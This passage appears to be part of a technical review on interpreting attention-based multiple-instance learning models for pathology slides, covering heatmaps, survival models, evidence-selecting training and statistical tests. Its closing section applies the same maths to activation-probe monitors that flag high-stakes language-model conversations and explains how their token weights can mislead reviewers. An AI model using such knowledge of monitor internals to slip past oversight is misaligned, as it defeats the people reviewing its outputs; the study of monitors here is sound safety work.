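Attention weights are also hard to check when a model predicts mutation, infection or survival. A pathologist can outline a metastasis on a slide, but not a TP53 mutation or the tissue that will shorten a patient's life. The labels come from DNA tests, virus tests or years of follow-up, and none of them identifies a particular patch.

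The standard MIL assumption doesn't allow for evidence against a label, but a model of infection or survival has to weigh evidence for and against. Suppose the patches that favour infection add 2.0 to one slide's score and the patches against it subtract 2.5, while on another slide the two amounts are 0.1 and 0.6. Both slides score −0.5 and get the same negative prediction, but the first has strong evidence both ways and the second has almost no sign of infection. Attention weights can't show this difference, just as they couldn't show which digits supported the label and which opposed it in the artificial bags.

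Patches can also matter in combination. Lymphocytes inside a head and neck tumour suggest HPV, while lymphocytes in healthy tonsil tissue are normal.

Survival adds a complication of its own. The models that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues trained divide the follow-up period into intervals. For each interval $k$, the head outputs a score $l_k$, and a sigmoid turns it into a hazard $h_k$, the probability that a patient who has survived so far dies in that interval. The probability of surviving past interval $k$ and the risk score $r$ are then

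$$S_k = \prod_{u \le k} (1 - h_u), \qquad r = -\sum_k S_k$$

Differentiating shows how much each interval's score affects the risk:

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial l_k} = h_k \sum_{j \ge k} S_j$$

With two intervals and hazards of 0.5, the risk rises at a rate of 0.375 per unit increase in the first interval's score and 0.125 per unit increase in the second's. A patch that raises the first score slightly and lowers the second by three times as much leaves the risk almost unchanged, but could still have the highest attention weight on the slide.

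### Consequences, correlates and causes

The tissue in a patch is at most a consequence of a mutation or an infection, not its cause, because the mutation or infection came first. Hense and colleagues describe HPV-positive tumours as generally producing no keratin, having darker and denser nuclei, and often lying in tissue rich in lymphocytes. These tumours also tend to start in the crypts of the tonsils, whereas HPV-negative tumours start in the surface lining. A model could therefore predict infection from normal tonsil tissue, which would correlate with the label without being a consequence of the infection.

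In survival prediction, the tissue is collected before the outcome, so a feature on the slide could contribute to a patient's death. It could also just be more common in patients who are older or whose cancer was found late. Removing patches from a digital slide can show that a model responds to the feature, but not that the feature affects survival. That requires evidence from outside the model, such as a trial of a treatment that alters the feature.

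### Gene expression measured spot by spot

Gene expression, the activity of a gene, is a molecular label that spatial transcriptomics can map by measuring it at many points across a tissue section. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used such measurements to check heatmaps from a model trained only on regional totals of expression.

They cut four breast cancer slides, each from a different patient, into regions of up to 10 × 10 patches, and labelled each region with its total measured expression of one gene. They trained a TransMIL model on the regions from three slides, then made heatmaps for the fourth and compared each patch's score with the expression measured in that patch. They repeated this so that every slide was held out once.

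The model's predicted totals correlated with the measured totals at 0.80 for the gene FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2. For FASN, the heatmaps from relevance propagation, integrated gradients and single-patch prediction correlated with the local measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. On the fourth, the correlation was moderate for integrated gradients and single-patch prediction and weaker for relevance propagation. For ERBB2, the three methods' correlations were 0.37 to 0.64 on two slides, 0.29 to 0.35 on another and about 0.15 on the last.

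Attention correlated less well than the other three methods for both genes. On the example FASN slide, the attention heatmap was noisy and missed the regions of high expression.

Part of this deficit may come from stitching the regions back together. Attention divides a fixed total among the patches of each region, however much of the gene the region expresses. If expression is 10 in every patch of one region and 0 in every patch of another, the average weight can be the same in both, and the stitched map won't show the difference. Single-patch prediction can show it because it estimates the amount of expression. Calculating the correlations within each region would show how much of the deficit remains.

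High correlations also don't prove that the model detected a visible effect of the gene. If tumour cells express more FASN than the tissue around them, any heatmap that highlights tumour will correlate with FASN. Comparing scores and expression among tumour patches alone would be a stricter test.

Four slides are too few to estimate how often such heatmaps succeed, and the team chose the two genes partly because a model could predict them well. They also tested only TransMIL, whose attention was a poor map of tumour even in metastasis detection, so ABMIL's attention might do better. The same check would not work for every molecular label, because a mutation that arose early may be in nearly all the tumour cells, and a map of it would look much like an outline of the tumour.

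### Tonsils and lymphocytes in HPV prediction

Attention could not separate the evidence for and against infection on the HPV slide described at the start, but Hense and colleagues found that it gave a reasonable explanation on a simpler slide, where the model correctly predicted infection.

To look for patterns across all the HPV-positive slides, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used relevance propagation to select the 10% of patches on each slide that most supported a prediction of infection. They then counted the cells of each type in those patches, inside and outside the tumour. Clustering the slides by these counts gave four groups and one outlier.

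In one group, 44% of the cells in the selected patches were inflammatory cells inside the tumour. A pathologist confirmed that lymphocytes had heavily infiltrated these tumours, which is a known sign of HPV. In another group, the selected patches contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. The team suggests that the model may have learned to recognise the anatomical site.

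If so, a raised lymphocyte count could reflect either the immune response to an infected tumour or the tonsil's own lymphoid tissue. The clustering can't separate the two because it included only HPV-positive slides. A model that relies on the site should also give raised scores to HPV-negative tonsil tumours and be less accurate when tested on tonsil tumours alone. Adding normal tonsil patches to HPV-negative slides from other sites would test the explanation more directly.

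In a third group, tumour cells made up 74% of the cells in the selected patches. On five of the group's slides, a pathologist found none of the typical signs of HPV and instead saw features of HPV-negative tumours, such as keratin. The model may have used a sign that pathologists don't know about, or it may have used a property of the hospital or the stain, and cell counts would not reveal that.

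*CLEAR-HPV* (2026) looks for recurring patterns among the patches that receive high attention weights from a trained model, such as CLAM. The patterns it finds, including keratin-producing tissue and basaloid tissue (small, dark, tightly packed cells), match what pathologists already associate with HPV status. This suggests that high-attention patches contain relevant tissue, but a search focused on them could miss evidence spread over many low-weight patches.

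### High attention that moves predicted risk the wrong way

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues tested attention in survival models by removing the 1% of patches with the highest weights. They trained ABMIL models on TCGA slides of breast cancer and melanoma, then took the quarter of slides with the highest predicted risk and the quarter with the lowest. One would expect the high-attention patches to raise the predicted risk on high-risk slides and lower it on low-risk slides.

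| Slides | Number of slides | High-attention patches moved risk the unexpected way |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk breast cancer | 256 | 102 (40%) |
| High-risk melanoma | 67 | 30 (45%) |
| Low-risk breast cancer | 256 | 20 (8%) |
| Low-risk melanoma | 67 | 7 (10%) |

On high-risk melanoma slides, attention was about as good as chance at finding patches that raised the predicted risk. It did much better on low-risk slides. This may be because both models give high weights to tissue associated with good survival, such as lymphocytes, even on slides that are high-risk overall.

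Under the deletion formula, even moderately high-risk tissue lowers a slide's score if the rest of the slide scores higher, so patches that moved the risk in the unexpected direction are not necessarily evidence of good survival.

A search for the patches with the largest effect on the output always found patches that moved the predicted risk in the expected direction. Since the search selects patches by their effect, this mostly confirms that the search works. Even a faithful explanation of a model reveals little about survival if the model predicts survival poorly. The melanoma model was a weak predictor, with a C-index of 0.557, compared with 0.667 for breast cancer and 0.5 for chance.

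### Adding and removing lymphocytes

Lymphocytes inside a tumour are an established sign of better survival in both cancers. To test whether the models had learned this, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added lymphocyte-rich patches from low-risk slides to high-risk ones, and separately removed such patches from low-risk slides.

| Change | Cancer | Mean risk before | Mean risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
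| Lymphocytes added to high-risk slides | Breast | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Lymphocytes added to high-risk slides | Melanoma | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Lymphocytes removed from low-risk slides | Breast | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Lymphocytes removed from low-risk slides | Melanoma | 0.064 | 0.126 |

Adding the lymphocyte-rich patches lowered the predicted risk substantially. Removing them raised it by 179% in breast cancer, but this was an increase of only 0.003, and the slides' predicted risk remained far below that of the high-risk group. The models therefore respond to lymphocyte-rich tissue, but most of their low-risk predictions depended on other features.

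The added patches came from low-risk slides, so they may also have contained other favourable features, such as less aggressive tumour cells or the stain of a particular hospital. Adding lymphocyte-free patches from the same slides would show how much of the effect is due to the lymphocytes.

The team also imitated a melanoma treatment in which doctors take lymphocytes from a patient's tumour, multiply them and infuse them back. They did this by copying each slide's own lymphocyte-rich patches. The predicted risk fell by 2.2% at twice the original number of these patches, 10.8% at ten times, 15.3% at twenty times and 20.8% at a hundred times.

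This looks like the dose response of a drug, but attention pooling with a linear head would produce one for any tissue that scores below the rest of the slide. If a group of patches has a total weight of $A$, having $n$ copies of it raises its share to

$$\frac{nA}{1 + (n-1)A}$$

With $A = 0.01$, ten copies have about 9% of the weight and a hundred copies have 50%. The slide's score moves steadily towards the score of the copied tissue, whatever that tissue is. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues say the experiment is meant to generate hypotheses and does not evaluate the treatment. It can identify patients whose predicted risk is sensitive to lymphocytes, but only a trial could show whether those patients benefit more.

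### Missed IDH mutations in glioma

Mutations in the IDH genes help predict how long patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, will survive. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained ABMIL models to detect these mutations on 873 slides and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89. They then examined 38 slides with a mutation that the models had missed.

Removing the 20% of patches with the highest attention corrected 16% of these errors. Removing the 20% that a search had identified as pushing the prediction towards "no mutation" corrected 76%. The two sets had a median overlap of 70%, so a small difference in which patches were removed could decide the outcome. On one slide, the sets overlapped by 89% and their heatmaps would look nearly identical, but removing the high-attention set raised the predicted probability of a mutation only from 0.24 to 0.30, while removing the other set raised it to 0.93.

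The result was similar for a transformer that ignores patch position. The search corrected 82% of its errors, compared with 18% for last-layer attention and 27% for attention rollout.

Again, the search had an advantage because it used the model's output to choose patches. It may also be able to turn a correct "no mutation" into an incorrect "mutation" by removing enough contrary evidence. Running the same search on slides without a mutation would show how easily this happens. If those predictions flipped just as often, we would learn little from the removed patches about why the model missed the real mutations. The experiment identifies tissue that the model counted as evidence against a mutation, but it does not show that the tissue lacked the mutation.

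### Rules that combine tissue types

All the heatmaps discussed so far give each patch one number, so they cannot show that a model needs two kinds of tissue together. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a model's behaviour with logical rules. The method sorts a slide's patches into a few tissue types, runs the model on every combination of types, and measures how well each rule correlates with the outputs.

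Suppose a slide contains only tumour and lymphocytes, and the model gives these probabilities of infection:

| Tissue left on the slide | Model's output | "Tumour and lymphocytes" | "Tumour or lymphocytes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Lymphocytes | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tumour | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

The "and" rule best describes the model on this slide. It correlates with the outputs at 0.99, compared with 0.69 for a rule that requires only tumour and 0.44 for the "or" rule.

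But correlation does not depend on the size of the outputs. If all four outputs were a tenth as large, the "and" rule would still have a correlation of 0.99, even though the model would never predict infection. A rule should therefore be reported together with the model's outputs.

In tests on bags of digits, the method recovered all three rules that Luo and colleagues had used to label the bags, with average correlations above 0.95. The explanations were unstable at first because models trained only on bags of 30 images had accuracy as low as 15% on smaller bags. Training on bags of varying size solved the problem, but made little difference on CAMELYON16.

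There, the rules revealed a weakness in a TransMIL model with an AUC of 0.995. On 25 of the 160 tumour slides, the best rules mostly treated normal tissue as evidence of metastasis. When Luo and colleagues added normal patches from these slides to tumour-free slides, 21 of the 25 predictions changed to positive. They attribute this to a shortcut, but unmarked tumour or a reaction in the surrounding tissue could also explain it. They show one slide where the tumour outlines seem incomplete.

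They then applied the rules to HPV prediction, using five combinations of cell type and location inside or outside the tumour. They clustered the slides by how well each rule fitted and called a cluster "HPV-like" if more than 20% of its slides were HPV-positive, and "HPV-unlike" otherwise. This put 13 of the 43 HPV-positive slides in the HPV-unlike group and 35 of the 389 HPV-negative slides in the HPV-like group. The grouping separated patients by survival slightly better than actual HPV status did (p = 0.04 versus 0.06).

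The difference between those p-values is too small to mean much. About 9% of random groupings with the same mix of HPV-positive and HPV-negative slides separated survival at least as well. The HPV-positive patients in the HPV-unlike group were also older, which could explain worse survival without any difference in the tumours. Luo and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory. It is a reason to study such patients in another cohort, but does not establish a new biological subtype.

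### Rewriting the tissue

*SCALE* edits the tissue's appearance and checks whether the prediction changes too. It first learns a set of visual concepts, such as keratin production, from 141 million patches. To make an HPV-negative slide look HPV-positive, it picks a concept associated with HPV-positive slides, uses the model's attention to choose which patches to edit, and redraws them with an image generator to show more of the concept. The original classifier then scores the edited slide.

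The edits changed predictions more effectively from HPV-positive to HPV-negative than the reverse. Redrawing half the patches of HPV-positive slides raised the average probability of "HPV-negative" to nearly 1. When HPV-negative slides were edited, the probability of "HPV-positive" passed 0.5 only after half the patches had changed, and it reached only about 0.7 when all of them had. Predicting infection may depend on more than the chosen concept, perhaps including the surrounding lymphoid tissue, or the generator may draw that concept less convincingly.

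Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two pathologists per case. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated the image from *SCALE* as more plausible than those from two simpler methods. In 58 of 60, they judged that the edited image fitted the intended class better than the original did. The first comparison was only with other methods' images, so it does not show that the images from *SCALE* could pass for real tissue. The cases also included prostate and colon tissue, so the figures are not specific to HPV.

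Attention helped identify which patches to edit. For the same number of edited patches, attention-guided editing moved the prediction at least as far as random editing in all nine types of change tested, and its advantage was among the largest when turning HPV-negative slides positive. This fits the way ABMIL computes its score. If the weights stay fixed and an edit changes patch $i$'s vector by $\Delta$, a linear head's score changes by $a_i \mathbf{c}^\top \Delta$. Replacing the tissue in a high-weight patch would therefore have a large effect, even if the current tissue contributes little.

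The edited slides show that a model responds to tissue with certain features, but the model may have relied on something else when it scored the original slide. A model that had learned both keratin and tonsil tissue could change its prediction after an edit to the keratin alone. The generator might also alter the tissue's colour or texture when it edits the intended feature. Redrawing the same patches without changing that feature would show how much of the change in prediction comes from the redrawing.

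## Models trained to select evidence, and statistical tests of what they select

Attention weights may make poor evidence because training optimises them only for classification. As a remedy, *GCE-MIL* proposes optimising the quality of the evidence directly. Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, also call attention weights a side effect of training.

Several groups have trained models to select evidence, and one group tests the selected patches statistically. Their evidence varies in strength. Agreement with outlines not used in training is fairly independent evidence of better selection, whereas a good score on the quantity that training optimised mainly shows that the training worked.

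### Adding up patch scores

The head in ABMIL receives only the averaged slide vector. In Additive MIL, Javed and colleagues apply the head $\psi$ to each weighted patch vector first and add up the results:

$$\text{ABMIL: } \psi\Big(\sum_k a_k \mathbf{h}_k\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{Additive MIL: } \sum_k \psi(a_k \mathbf{h}_k)$$

Each patch then has a signed score for every class, and the patch scores for a class add up exactly to the slide's score for that class. If the head is linear, the two formulas agree apart from the bias, so the change matters only for heads with a hidden layer.

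Javed and colleagues prove that the patch scores are proportional to Shapley values if adding or removing patches leaves the attention weights unchanged. A patch's Shapley value is the change in the slide's score from adding that patch, averaged over every order in which the patches could be added. In practice, removing a patch makes softmax redistribute its weight among the remaining patches, and the proportionality no longer holds. In the earlier three-patch slide, the fat, the tumour and the inflamed tissue contribute −0.30, +1.50 and −0.30. Their Shapley values with redistribution, counting an empty slide as 0, are −1.43, +3.72 and −1.39.

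For a more independent check, Javed and colleagues compared patch-score and attention heatmaps with a pathologist's outlines on the CAMELYON16 test slides. Both heatmaps came from the same trained model, so differences in accuracy could not affect the comparison. The patch scores had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for attention, a modest gain reported without error bars. The sign of the patch scores was also useful for debugging. When the model called one tumour-free slide malignant, the patch scores showed that the error came from germinal centres, the areas of a lymph node where immune cells multiply. The attention heatmap of that slide did not show the cause.

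In early tests, making ABMIL additive raised its AUC on CAMELYON16 from a low baseline of 0.750 to 0.846 and made little difference on lung and kidney subtyping. Chraki and colleagues used a stronger encoder and found that Additive MIL scored lower than ABMIL, with AUCs of 0.982 versus 0.987 on CAMELYON16 and 0.946 versus 0.976 on lung subtyping.

The limitation is clearer when the label depends on a combination of items, as in the Adjacent Pairs task. Suppose each digit adds a fixed amount to the score. The bags {0, 1} and {2, 3} are positive because their digits are consecutive, while {0, 2} and {1, 3} are negative. The two positive bags together contain the same four digits as the two negative bags, so both pairs have the same total score. The positive bags therefore cannot both score above the threshold while the negative bags both score below it.

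Attention weights loosen this restriction a little, because they make each patch's contribution depend on the rest of the bag. Even so, Chraki and colleagues measured an AUC of 81.0 for Additive MIL, compared with 85.7 for ABMIL and 94.6 for TransMIL. Javed and colleagues had warned that additivity makes a model less expressive, though they found no practical example of this in their data.

TransMIL can also have an additive head, but it mixes information between patches before the head scores them, so the exact score at one position may come partly from tissue elsewhere. Sun and colleagues object that an additive heatmap only highlights regions and so offers its users limited insight.

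### A gate that must cover several tissue features

The GCE method adds a gate to an existing MIL model and trains the two together. A small network turns each patch's vector and position into a number $s_i$, and the gate is

$$\pi_i = \mathrm{sigm}(s_i / T)$$

During training, $T$ falls from 1.0 to 0.4, which pushes the gates towards fully open or fully closed. A patch with $s_i = 1$, for example, has a gate of 0.73 at the start and 0.92 at the end. For ABMIL, the method adds $\log \pi_i$ to the patch's raw attention score. This multiplies the exponentiated score by $\pi_i$, so a patch with a closed gate drops out of the average.

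The training loss includes a penalty if the average gate exceeds 5%. Another term ties the gates to eight short descriptions of tissue, such as "gland formation" and "mitotic activity". TITAN, a model that links pathology images with text, turns each description into a vector. The match $r_{im}$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely patch $i$ resembles description $m$, and the coverage of that description is

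$$v_m = 1 - \prod_i (1 - \pi_i r_{im})$$

When the gates are fully open, one patch with a match of 0.8 gives coverage of 0.80. A second such patch raises it to 0.96 and a third to 0.992. More patches of the same tissue add very little, so the formula favours patches that match a description not yet covered.

After training, the software keeps every patch whose gate is above 0.5. It then adds the patches that increase coverage most until coverage reaches 0.95 for all eight descriptions. This step is meant to make the selection recoverable, meaning that the final patches give nearly the same prediction as the soft gates did in training.

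The coverage target applies even to descriptions that don't fit the slide, such as necrosis, which is on the breast list but absent from many slides. The target is also easy to reach. With the published settings, a patch with zero similarity to a description still has a match of 0.23, and 12 such patches are enough for a coverage of 0.95. Selecting 5% of 10,000 patches gives 500, so high coverage is weak evidence that the selected tissue is relevant. However, the descriptions seem to help during training. When random vectors replaced them, removing the selected patches lowered performance by only 0.115, instead of 0.412.

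GCE raised Macro-F1 by 0.024 and C-index by 0.014, averaged over nine models and nine datasets. Keeping only the selected patches raised performance by 0.004, whereas keeping only the high-attention patches of an ordinary model had lowered it by 0.078.

This result needs some caution because the model was trained with the gates in place. Slides reduced to the selected patches therefore resemble its training inputs, unlike slides with those patches removed. The paper describes its recoverability measure as aligned with the optimisation. It also reports average performance on the selected patches alone as both 0.722 and 0.533, under definitions that appear identical. If the lower figure is right, the patches are much less sufficient than the headline result suggests.

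Outlines on CAMELYON16 provide better evidence, since GCE did not train on them. The table shows four of the six models tested.

| Model | Dice, original | Dice, with GCE | FROC, original | FROC, with GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABMIL | 0.421 | 0.547 | 0.398 | 0.487 |
| CLAM | 0.459 | 0.572 | 0.426 | 0.503 |
| TransMIL | 0.103 | 0.398 | 0.487 | 0.547 |
| DTFD-MIL | 0.525 | 0.604 | 0.471 | 0.518 |

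GCE improved both measures for every model, covering more of the outlined tumour and finding more separate metastases. But some of the gain may come from TITAN, which adds information about tissue that the original models lack. Scoring TITAN's matches against the same outlines, without any gate, would show how much of the gain comes from learning to select.

### How few patches preserve a prediction

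Jung and colleagues train for the smallest sufficient set. They start from a trained TransMIL model and add a selection head, which gives each patch a score $z_i$ between 0 and 1. During training, the model processes three versions of each slide: the full slide, a "keep" version with each patch vector multiplied by $z_i$, and a "drop" version with each vector multiplied by $1 - z_i$. If $p$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, the loss includes the terms

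$$\max(\tau - p_{\text{keep}},\, 0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(p_{\text{drop}} - \beta,\, 0)$$

The first term penalises the model if the selected patches give the correct class a probability below the target $\tau$. The second penalises it if the remaining patches give that class a probability above $\beta$. Further terms penalise scattered selections and limit how many patches are selected by penalising a high average $z_i$.

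Jung and colleagues ranked the patches by selection score and revealed them one at a time. The probability of the correct class reached 90% after an average of 8.2 patches in lung cancer subtyping, 7.2 in prostate cancer and 16.0 in breast cancer. The lung slides had about 6,000 patches each, so 8.2 patches is about 0.14% of a slide. Accuracy did not fall, and the AUC on the lung task rose from 0.969 to 0.983.

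These counts have no baseline, because Jung and colleagues consider them undefined for models without a selection head. But one could reveal an ordinary model's patches in order of attention and count them in the same way. Eight high-attention patches were often enough for the ordinary ABMIL model that *GCE-MIL* examined on BRACS, so a small count does not by itself show a benefit of the new training.

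The count also stops the first time the probability reaches 90%. The probability on the lung task averaged 0.864 over the whole range from no patches to all of them, so on some slides it must have fallen back below 90% or never reached it.

On the lung task, the head selected 0.2% of the patches, and the correct class had a probability of 0.000 on the drop version. With only two classes, the model must have classified what was left of an adenocarcinoma slide as squamous cell carcinoma with near certainty. Tumour fills most of a typical TCGA lung slide, so a pathologist could make the right diagnosis from the remaining 99.8%. The selected patches are necessary for this model because the penalty on the remaining patches trained it to reject that diagnosis without them.

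Jung and colleagues show selected patches on two lung slides, where they fall on relevant tumour. Their only other evidence for better selection is a set of quantities close to the training target. They did not compare the selections with outlines, although other researchers have measured localisation on PANDA, the prostate dataset that Jung and colleagues used. Another useful test would be to give the eight patches to a separately trained model, or to a pathologist, and see whether the diagnosis is still correct. If only the original model can use them, the head may have learned to encode the diagnosis in its choice of patches in a way that only its own classifier can decode.

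### A second attention map that argues against the first

Chraki and colleagues train for contrast. Their model, CAR-MIL, is an ABMIL with a second attention network that uses the same patch vectors and the same head. Let $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u}'$ be the raw attention scores from the two networks, and $F(\mathbf{u})$ and $F(\mathbf{u}')$ the resulting class scores. For a slide with label $y$, the training loss is

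$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(F(\mathbf{u}), y) + \alpha\, \mathrm{CE}(F(\mathbf{u}) - F(\mathbf{u}'), y) + \lambda\, D(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{u}')$$

where CE is the usual classification loss, applied after softmax. The first term trains the main prediction. The second rewards a main attention map that supports the correct class more strongly than the second map does. $D$ is a distance that keeps the two sets of raw attention scores close, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ set the balance.

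The three-patch slide, which has a score of 0.90, shows what the second map could reveal. Lowering the tumour's raw attention by 2 and leaving the rest unchanged reduces the score to −0.51, so the prediction becomes negative. The drop in attention correctly identifies the tumour as supporting evidence. But raising the inflamed tissue's raw attention by 2 instead has almost the same effect, reducing the score to −0.52. The average absolute change in raw attention is also the same, so neither the distance nor the prediction does much to favour one map over the other during training.

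The table gives the average area under the precision-recall curve (out of 100) for ABMIL and CAR-MIL on the digit bags, first for the supporting images alone and then for supporting and opposing images together.

| Task | ABMIL, supporting | CAR-MIL, supporting | ABMIL, both | CAR-MIL, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Bags | 86.8 | 86.8 | 53.1 | 89.7 |
| Adjacent Pairs | 76.9 | 85.7 | 61.5 | 84.6 |

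On 4-Bags, CAR-MIL's whole improvement over ABMIL comes from the opposing images, which CAR-MIL ranks with its second map. ABMIL has no map for these images, so Chraki and colleagues reversed its attention ranking, which puts irrelevant digits at the top. On Adjacent Pairs, CAR-MIL also ranked the supporting images higher, and bag AUC rose from 85.7 to 94.1.

The gain is smaller on real tissue. Measured against the tumour outlines in CAMELYON16, ABMIL's attention scored 93.2. CAR-MIL scored 94.8 when $D$ was the average absolute difference and 91.7 when it was a cosine distance. ACMIL, which spreads attention without a second map, scored 95.4. Training against a contrasting map therefore has no clear advantage in finding tumour.

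As Chraki and colleagues removed the top-ranked patches from breast cancer slides, CAR-MIL's confidence fell steadily, but ABMIL's did not. This is evidence from an intervention, but the comparison would have been fairer if ABMIL's patches had been ranked by contribution. The team ranked them by unsigned attention weights, whereas it ranked CAR-MIL's patches by the difference between that model's two attention maps, which training had tied directly to the class score.

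The meaning of the second map also depends on which distance is used. On BRACS, the two maps had an average correlation of −0.67 with the absolute difference, so the second was close to a reversed copy of the first. With the cosine distance, the correlation averaged 0.20 but varied so much (standard deviation 0.63) that it must have been positive on some slides and negative on others. Chraki and colleagues describe the second map as showing "refuting or neutral evidence", and a pathologist would need to know which of the two a highlighted region was.

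### Testing patches that attention has already picked

In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) test whether a high-attention patch differs from normal tissue by more than random variation would explain. They do not change how ABMIL is trained.

An ordinary significance test is invalid for a patch selected using the same data. Suppose a measurement on normal patches follows a standard normal distribution, attention selects only patches that measure above 2, and one selected patch measures 2.3. An ordinary one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.011, which overstates the evidence that the tissue is abnormal because the test ignores that every selected patch measures above 2, including normal ones. Among normal patches above 2, 47% measure at least 2.3, so the correct p-value is 0.47.

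Selective inference is the general name for this correction, which calculates the p-value only over data that would have led to the same selection. Hashimoto and colleagues first find the three normal patches most similar to the selected patch and take the most central of the three as a reference. They then measure the distance between the two vectors:

$$t = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{ref}} \rVert}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

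Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the selected patch, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference and $\sigma$ is the size of the random variation in each entry. For a pair of patches fixed in advance, with no real difference between them, this distance follows a known distribution (the chi distribution). The corrected p-value is

$$p = P(T \ge t \mid T \in \mathcal{Z})$$

where $T$ is a random distance from that distribution. $\mathcal{Z}$ contains the distances at which the patch would still exceed the attention threshold and the procedure would still choose the same reference. The software finds $\mathcal{Z}$ by moving the two vectors closer together and further apart along the line between them and checking both conditions.

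Using a similar normal patch as the reference creates a bias in the opposite direction, because it makes the distance small and an ordinary test then finds too few differences. In most of the simulations, this bias was stronger than the one from attention, and the uncorrected test had a false positive rate below the nominal 5%. Its rate was too high only when the attention threshold was so high that only one normal patch in 10,000 exceeds it. The corrected test's false positive rate stayed close to 5% in both situations.

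Hashimoto and colleagues then used CAMELYON16 slides from one hospital, with 9 test slides containing macrometastases and 30 normal ones. They called a patch's attention high if it exceeded the 95th percentile for patches from a separate set of normal slides.

| Slides | High-attention patches tested | Significantly different from normal tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Macrometastases | 1,962 | 57.0% |
| Normal | 297 | 3.7% |

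The rate on normal slides is close to the 5% expected by chance. On the tumour slides, 43% of the high-attention patches did not differ significantly from their reference. They may still be abnormal, since the test may have missed real differences. With a standard Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value to allow for the number of possible selections, only 11.7% would have been significant.

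The threshold may be as useful as the test. It is the same raw attention value for every slide, so it avoids the hot spots that rescaling within each slide forces onto a heatmap. It selected about 218 patches per tumour slide and 10 per normal slide.

In the CAMELYON16 experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues used the tumour outlines only for display, so they did not directly count correct selections. Comparing the significant patches with the outlines would show how many contain tumour. The exact guarantee also assumes that $\sigma$ is known, but they had to estimate it from 11 normal slides.

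The test compares patches with normal tissue and does not measure their effect on the model's prediction. Ink or a fold could differ significantly from normal tissue, and a significant patch could still have little effect on the slide's score.

### Explaining an ordinary model instead

All the new training methods restrict or change the model. An alternative is to train a model for accuracy and explain it afterwards. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, 2022) introduced explanation methods that work with any MIL model. On several datasets, these methods were up to 30% more accurate than models with built-in explanations.

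Results on the digit bags also support this alternative. In tests by Chraki and colleagues, single-image prediction with an ordinary ABMIL scored 87.7 on 4-Bags for supporting and opposing images together, close to CAR-MIL's 89.7. On Adjacent Pairs, it scored 78.5, compared with CAR-MIL's 84.6. CAR-MIL also classified the Adjacent Pairs bags better, so part of its lead there may come from having learned the rule more fully.

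Computing time is one argument against post hoc explanation. In the *GCE-MIL* comparison, occlusion took 8.7 times as long as reading off the attention weights, while GCE took 1.08 times as long. This argument applies mainly to methods that rerun the model many times, not to the contributions of an ABMIL with a linear head.

A better argument for training a model to select evidence is that explaining a model does not change what it relies on. On a slide with redundant evidence, no method of explaining an ordinary model can find a small necessary set of patches. If a pathologist is to check predictions from a few patches, the model has to be trained to make that possible. But GCE and ReaMIL produce new models, so the patches they select do not explain the predictions of a model a hospital already uses.

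## Reading the token weights of a language-model monitor

A language-model monitor is a classifier that checks what a language model reads, writes or computes for unwanted content or behaviour. Some monitors use the same pooling step as ABMIL. When one of these monitors flags a conversation of several thousand words, a reviewer will want to know which words were responsible, and the attention weights seem to identify them.

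The monitor's mathematics is close enough to ABMIL's that several results from pathology apply directly. But a language model mixes information between words before the monitor receives it, which changes what a high weight means.

### From token activations to one verdict

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each layer, it computes a vector for every token, called the token's activation. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Running it adds very little computation because the language model already computes the activations.

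In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, with 8,192 numbers for each token. Each training text had one label, high-stakes or low-stakes, so a probe had to combine the activations from many tokens into one score.

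Let $\mathbf{h}_k$ be the activation of token $k$ in a text of $K$ tokens. The simplest probe scores every token with a learned vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ and takes the mean:

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{h}_k$$

A softmax probe gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. The temperature $\varphi$, which McKenzie and colleagues set to 5, controls how much more:

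$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{h}_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{\exp(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{h}_k/\varphi)}{\sum_j \exp(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top \mathbf{h}_j/\varphi)}$$

An attention probe learns one vector for the weights and another for the scores:

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, \boldsymbol{\theta}_v^\top \mathbf{h}_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp(\boldsymbol{\theta}_q^\top \mathbf{h}_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\boldsymbol{\theta}_q^\top \mathbf{h}_j)}$$

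In each case, a sigmoid turns $s$ into a probability.

The attention probe is an ABMIL model with a linear head. Tokens correspond to patches, the whole exchange between user and model to the slide, and $\boldsymbol{\theta}_v$ to the head's vector $\mathbf{c}$. A token's own score is therefore $s_k = \boldsymbol{\theta}_v^\top \mathbf{h}_k$, and its contribution is $a_k s_k$, as for a patch. The only real difference is that ABMIL computes the raw attention score with a small tanh network, while the probe uses a single dot product.

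The softmax probe's weights are easier to interpret than the attention probe's because they rise with the tokens' own scores, so the highest-weighted token is always the one that most favours a positive verdict. In an attention probe, the two learned vectors can point in unrelated directions, so the highest weight can fall on a token that counts against the verdict.

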